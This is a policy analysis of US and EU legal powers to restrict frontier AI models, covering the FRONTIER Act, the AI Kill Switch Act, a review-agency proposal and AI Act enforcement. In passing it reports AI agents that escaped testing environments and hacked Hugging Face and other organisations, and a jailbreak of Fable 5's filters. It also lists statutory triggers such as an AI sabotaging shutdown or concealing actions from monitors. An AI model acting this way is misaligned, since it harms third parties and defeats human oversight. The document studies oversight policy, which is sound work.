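Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses models in practice. He accepts that no single step created such a system and bases his argument on the sequence of events, in which the government forced Anthropic's models offline, asked OpenAI two weeks later to hold back GPT-5.6, and then decided when OpenAI could release it. He thinks no developer could regard a request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

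Many conservatives and libertarians agree. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration's answer is in the order, which makes the framework voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. The White House has described its dealings with the laboratories as collaboration. Some evidence supports this account. The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, no release is publicly known to have been refused under the framework, and OpenAI has released two models that it places in its own highest category of cyber danger. Companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate,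 since the federal government is a large customer and a completed review could reassure other buyers.

A company needs a licence, though, if it will be penalised for going ahead without one, even when the penalty is set out in a different document. Lutnick can reimpose export controls on Anthropic if it breaks its promises, which include working with the government on protocols for future models. For Anthropic, then, the review is close to a licence condition. In July, Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, extended the threat to others when he warned Congress about companies that did not follow the new review process. His warning is hard to reconcile with a voluntary review.

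The description fits only a handful of companies. Small laboratories and open-weight developers are not required to undergo the review, and in practice it is not available to them, because a small laboratory may not know how to submit a model and the framework does not cover open-weight developers.

Companies that take part lack some of the protections of a real licensing system. An exporter who applies for a licence can look up the controls, expect a decision or a referral within 90 days and appeal a refusal, though only to the same department. No comparable rules for the framework have been made public. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to its text and whether a developer may share a model with other governments.

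De Mooy proposes a maximum length for the review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and explains why. Officials would choose from a short list of possible outcomes and give written reasons. A developer who disagrees could appeal to a different government authority. The time limit resembles the deadline that *Freedman* set for film censors, although De Mooy's appeal would not have to go before a judge.

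Some critics have the opposite complaint, that the scheme is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a workable basis for regulation but regrets that it did not make the review mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could miss important models if major developers decline to join or if the criteria are too narrow. The two complaints are compatible, because a mandatory review under a statute would bind every developer it covered and give them published rules to rely on.

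### Reporting capabilities without delaying release

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, published by the research institute IAPS before the order, proposes a way for the government to learn about dangerous abilities early without giving it any power over release. The proposal adapts the way security researchers report software flaws. Someone who discovers that a model can do something dangerous, or something useful for defence, would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that can prepare for the threat.

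Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. Congress would choose the coordinator and clarify the law so that people outside government could report safely. The President or Congress would decide which agencies led the response to each kind of threat. Developers would have to be ready to receive and respond to reports from independent researchers. They and the government would agree on common terms for describing a capability and judging its urgency.

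Such a system might have helped in June, when Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about the company's finding on Fable 5 and they issued an order about a day later. A coordinator with technical staff could have compared the finding with what other models could do and sent it to the people best able to judge it.

GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July under another part of the order, collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. The IAPS proposal instead concerns what models can do, so defenders could learn about a new kind of attack before anyone had used it on a particular program.

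Because the coordinator could not hold back a model, a mistaken report would harm the developer much less than a mistaken restriction, and appeals would matter less. But defenders would get only as much time as the developer allows, which is enough to prepare if the developer reports an ability months before launch but not if it reports the week before. A warning also doesn't give defenders the model, which a hospital or a bank may need to run on its own software to find what an attacker would find. Somebody would still have to decide who gets that early access.

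## Laws and bills that set out criteria and appeals for restricting a model

Executive Order 14409 gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government restrict an AI model under stated conditions and let the developer object. Neither has become law. The European Union (EU) already has such a law, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models.

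### The FRONTIER Act's test

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill concerns disclosure and auditing. For example, the largest developers would have to hire an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to check how they manage risk. If that organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

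Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model only if it is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with fewer operations would fall outside the law.

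A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of these things in the incident:

- give help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
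- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This test is less precise than its numbers make it look. Obernolte's text sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. It also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster need not be close. A model that might help somebody cause a disaster in two years could arguably qualify today. Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case was much stricter because it required direct and immediate harm.

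### From a provisional order to a judge

The Secretary would normally give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. The bill sets no minimum time for these steps. If the Secretary decides that the danger leaves no time for them, the Secretary can issue the order first, but must explain that decision in writing and let the developer try to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

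The first order is provisional. The Secretary can issue it on a preliminary determination, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts. Every order must describe what creates the risk, what the developer may not do, what would end the restriction, and any repair that would remove the risk.

An order may also cover only particular users, uses or means of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. Under such a power, Lutnick could have restricted Fable 5 until Anthropic had a filter that blocked Amazon's technique, without mentioning anyone's nationality.

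The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The developer may see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Anthropic had neither protection in June. But the bill does not define "adequate". The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would also run the hearing, so the department would be judging its own order.

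A final order needs a written finding that states the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them and attach the results. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding the hearing or after the developer has let the ten days pass. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

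The Secretary must lift either kind of order once its stated conditions are met or the imminent risk has gone. A developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer with written reasons within 14 days.

A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a timetable within ten days of the suit and may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department from this kind of review. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court.

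Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. A developer that accused the Secretary of issuing a particular order out of spite might not qualify for this exception, because it would be challenging the order rather than the law.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully violated one could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

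### The June order under these rules

The table compares what happened with the deadlines that would have applied if the Act had been in force, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had both exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and Lutnick had served a provisional order on the evening of Friday 12 June.

| Date | What the Act would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or written reasons for skipping them; an order stating its basis and how it could end | Telephone calls, then a letter without supporting facts |
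| 15 June | A copy of the order and its basis sent to Congress | Three days later, four House members were asking for the criteria |
| 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing | Negotiations |
| 26 June | An answer on lifting the order, if Anthropic had applied on 12 June | Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 22 July | Last possible day for the hearing decision | Lutnick had lifted the controls on 30 June |
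| 27 July | Last day of the provisional order | |

The actual controls ended before Anthropic could have counted on a hearing decision under the bill, and long before a judge could have reviewed the order. The bill would have helped the company most on the first day, by requiring Lutnick to choose among the reasons officials gave in June and state what Anthropic had to do about it. It is less clear that he would have had to wait before acting, because officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, and a Secretary could argue that this was a chance to fix the problem.

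The minor flaws that Anthropic described fall far short of $1 billion in damage, so they would not have been enough for Amazon's bypass to meet the threshold. Officials would also have had to show that the same technique worked on much more dangerous requests, that Fable 5 would then be as capable as Mythos 5, and that a model of that class could help somebody cause a disaster in a single attack.

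They had some evidence for the last step, including the NSA's reported test of Mythos on classified systems. The two sides disagreed about the first step. A preliminary determination might have been enough for a provisional order, but Lutnick would probably have struggled at a hearing unless he could show that the technique worked against serious targets.

Restricting Mythos 5 would have required a separate argument. Anthropic had deliberately lifted some of that model's safeguards for approved organisations, so a way around Fable 5's filters showed little about Mythos 5. Lutnick would have had to explain why those organisations were dangerous users, and two weeks later he decided that more than 100 of them were not dangerous.

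Under the bill, Anthropic's argument that rival models could produce the same results might have carried less weight than it did in public. The bill excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so an exploit that GPT-5.5 would also write does not qualify. Anthropic could still reply that help any competitor's customer can get is "publicly available" and so does not count as weapons assistance in the first place.

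The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed on that ground by other means. This clause looks like a direct response to the events of June. However, Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future Secretary could avoid the clause by giving the same reason for an export order and denying that it had anything to do with catastrophic risk. The clause might also cover informal requests, such as the administration's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, but a developer that agrees to a request is unlikely to sue over it.

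### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

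The bill covers AI systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. The company must also offer the system as a service or through a similar connection, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill therefore excludes developers that only publish weights for download. Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year, which is more flexible than a threshold that can only rise.

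The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown tools
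- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind has a damage threshold. A model that once hid a trivial action from its monitoring software could trigger the power, and the response would only have to be proportionate.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the June shutdown, but the bill's text fits neither case well. In the June case, Amazon's researchers had found a way for a person to misuse Fable 5. They had not reported that the model was pursuing its own goals or had hurt anyone, and the bill does not let the Secretary act on a warning before an incident. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion for structured testing applied. The government's best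 reply would be that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out.

An order under this bill has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to give the company a written finding, although Congress gets a report. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in effect in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.

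The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not require it to ask the Secretary first, so Anthropic could have gone to court within days of 12 June. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have had to wait for a final order, perhaps until July. But this bill has fewer protections than the FRONTIER Act. It sets no deadline for the judges and gives the company no right to see the evidence, and a judge who has only the government's summary may be reluctant to suspend a shutdown.

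Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gave the larger figure as a maximum "per violation", which understates the total a company could owe if it refused to comply for many days. The company would get a hearing before a fine but not before a shutdown.

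### A proposal for a permanent review agency

Both bills leave the judgement to a cabinet secretary. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, thinks somebody more independent should check the evidence. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks, 2026), he writes that in June the government had no trusted body to evaluate Amazon's claim and no law designed for acting on the result. Officials would still turn to export controls if they had only the evaluator, and could act on an untested claim if they had only the law.

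He would build the agency from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and publish written findings. If somebody reported an acute threat later, the agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review. It could then order a temporary remedy, have outsiders validate the evidence, and issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the result.

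The remedy would depend on the finding. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in what attackers could do might lead to narrower access and better logging. A dangerous ability behind weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions. Rasser reserves emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

The 72 hours would have run from Jassy's call on Thursday 11 June to Sunday 14 June. The reviewers would have had to decide whether Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic maintained, or a general way to reach Mythos's abilities. Three days is enough to repeat Amazon's examples and try harder ones, which would have produced better evidence than either side has made public.

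The agency would need much more money than CAISI has. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would need $84 million a year. To address the fear that companies or politicians would control the agency, he would fund it from the federal budget instead of industry fees, give its leaders fixed and staggered terms, and make Congress reauthorise it periodically.

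The more difficult objection is that a compulsory review before release is the licensing system that Executive Order 14409 disclaims. Rasser accepts the comparison but argues that a scheduled 30 days would overlap with the developer's own testing and cost less than an unpredictable shutdown. That is plausible for a company the size of Anthropic, but less so for a small developer whose model would wait in the same queue.

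### Where the American proposals stand

Rasser's proposal has no bill of its own. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September markup, in which a committee would amend the FRONTIER Act and vote on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Lieu said in August that his own bill had to pass in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*).

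House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to the headline of Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As of early December, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act is known to have passed the House. Unless they become law before the new Congress sits in January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

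### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act places continuing duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting those duties or whether the model poses systemic risks. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model.

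Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a risk be reduced only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. That condition does not apply to withdrawal, which is a harsher measure but only has to be necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

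A European restriction would apply to a model's availability on the EU market, so a provider could comply by closing its service to customers in the EU. The provider would not have to determine users' citizenship, the problem that shut Fable 5 down for everyone. Some users would disguise their location, but the provider could keep serving customers elsewhere.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights set out in an older EU product safety regulation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In urgent cases, they can act first and hear the company afterwards. If these rules had governed the June order, Anthropic would have had until 26 June to respond, unless the authorities had treated the case as urgent.

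*Article 101* sets out a fuller procedure for fines. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. That power covers only fines, so a provider that wanted a restriction lifted would have to bring an ordinary action to annul it. The restriction would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

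The European Commission has added detailed rules in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they took effect on 10 August and cover the choice of experts, written replies to preliminary findings and access to the case file. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the industry group CCIA Europe had objected to a draft clause that would have let the Commission order interim measures against a model. It argued that the clause went beyond the AI Act and gave providers no right to be heard. It also warned that such measures could disrupt many products built on the model, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

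The Commission is not known to have restricted any model under these powers. Their first test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

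Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act, which exempts research, applies to these incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the two companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the exemption covers a model until its release, the Commission cannot prevent harm that the model causes before then. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, expressly covers development and internal use.

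### Whether hearings are too slow

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Commission had not opened a formal case by early December. Anyone worried about a fast-moving attack could reasonably conclude that officials need to act before holding hearings.

All of these designs allow for that. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can take effect within minutes of the Secretary's decision, and the hearing comes later. A slow hearing therefore harms the developer and its customers, while the public remains protected. This arrangement suits a model served online because the provider can restore access if officials were wrong.

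Finding out whether the danger is real takes longer. Rasser answers that an emergency review would check one specific claim against results the agency already had from its pre-release review. That should work for a model the agency knows well, but less well for a model that had changed a great deal since that review or for an ability nobody had thought to test.

Slow procedures can also delay a fix. A FRONTIER Act order covers modified versions of the model unless the Secretary provides otherwise, so a developer could fix the fault within days and still have to wait up to 14 more days for permission to use the fix. The bill allows, but does not require, the Secretary to avoid this delay by writing the order so that it ends when a named safeguard passes a named test.

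### Whether temporary orders stay temporary

Thousands of one-year patent secrecy orders remain in force through renewal, which gives good reason to doubt that officials let temporary restrictions expire. The FRONTIER Act makes renewal harder by requiring the Secretary to make a new written finding based on current facts, publish it with any necessary redactions, and send it to Congress within three days. The developer can challenge each renewal in court. But the bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, and the developer does not get another hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof. After the first few weeks, the developer would have to persuade a judge that the Secretary's reasoning was arbitrary, which is much harder than pointing out that the evidence is weak.

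Even one final order could outlast a model's commercial life. If Lutnick had used the full 45 days starting in June and then issued a 90-day final order, the restriction would have run until 25 October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks after GPT-5.6. The bill also extends an order by default to any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs or weights, so the order might have covered Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, if Anthropic trained it that way.

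Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a judge's approval for a second 90 days. By then officials would have had more than four months to gather evidence, so they could hardly claim there was no time for a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act needs a more basic change, because an order under it never expires and nothing prompts the Secretary to reconsider it unless the company asks.

### Who cannot appeal

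Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June, would have been worse off under the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because at that stage the court could have heard only a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Once the Secretary issued a final order, Legion could have read the published reasons and tried to sue, but only the developer would have had the rights to a hearing, to the evidence and to apply for the order's removal. If Anthropic had preferred to negotiate, as it did in June, no one would have used those rights.

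The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to notify its users of an order where practicable, but gives only the company a right to petition. In Europe, the procedural rights also belong to the provider. To have the EU courts annul a restriction, a customer would generally have to show that it concerned them directly and individually, which is difficult for one of millions of users.

The bills and the AI Act's rules on restricting models deal with what the government may require of a developer, so they would not give an appeal to a security researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI has turned away. Under a FRONTIER Act order, the Secretary could also bar particular people or categories of people from a model, and those people could not ask for a hearing on whether they belonged in the category.
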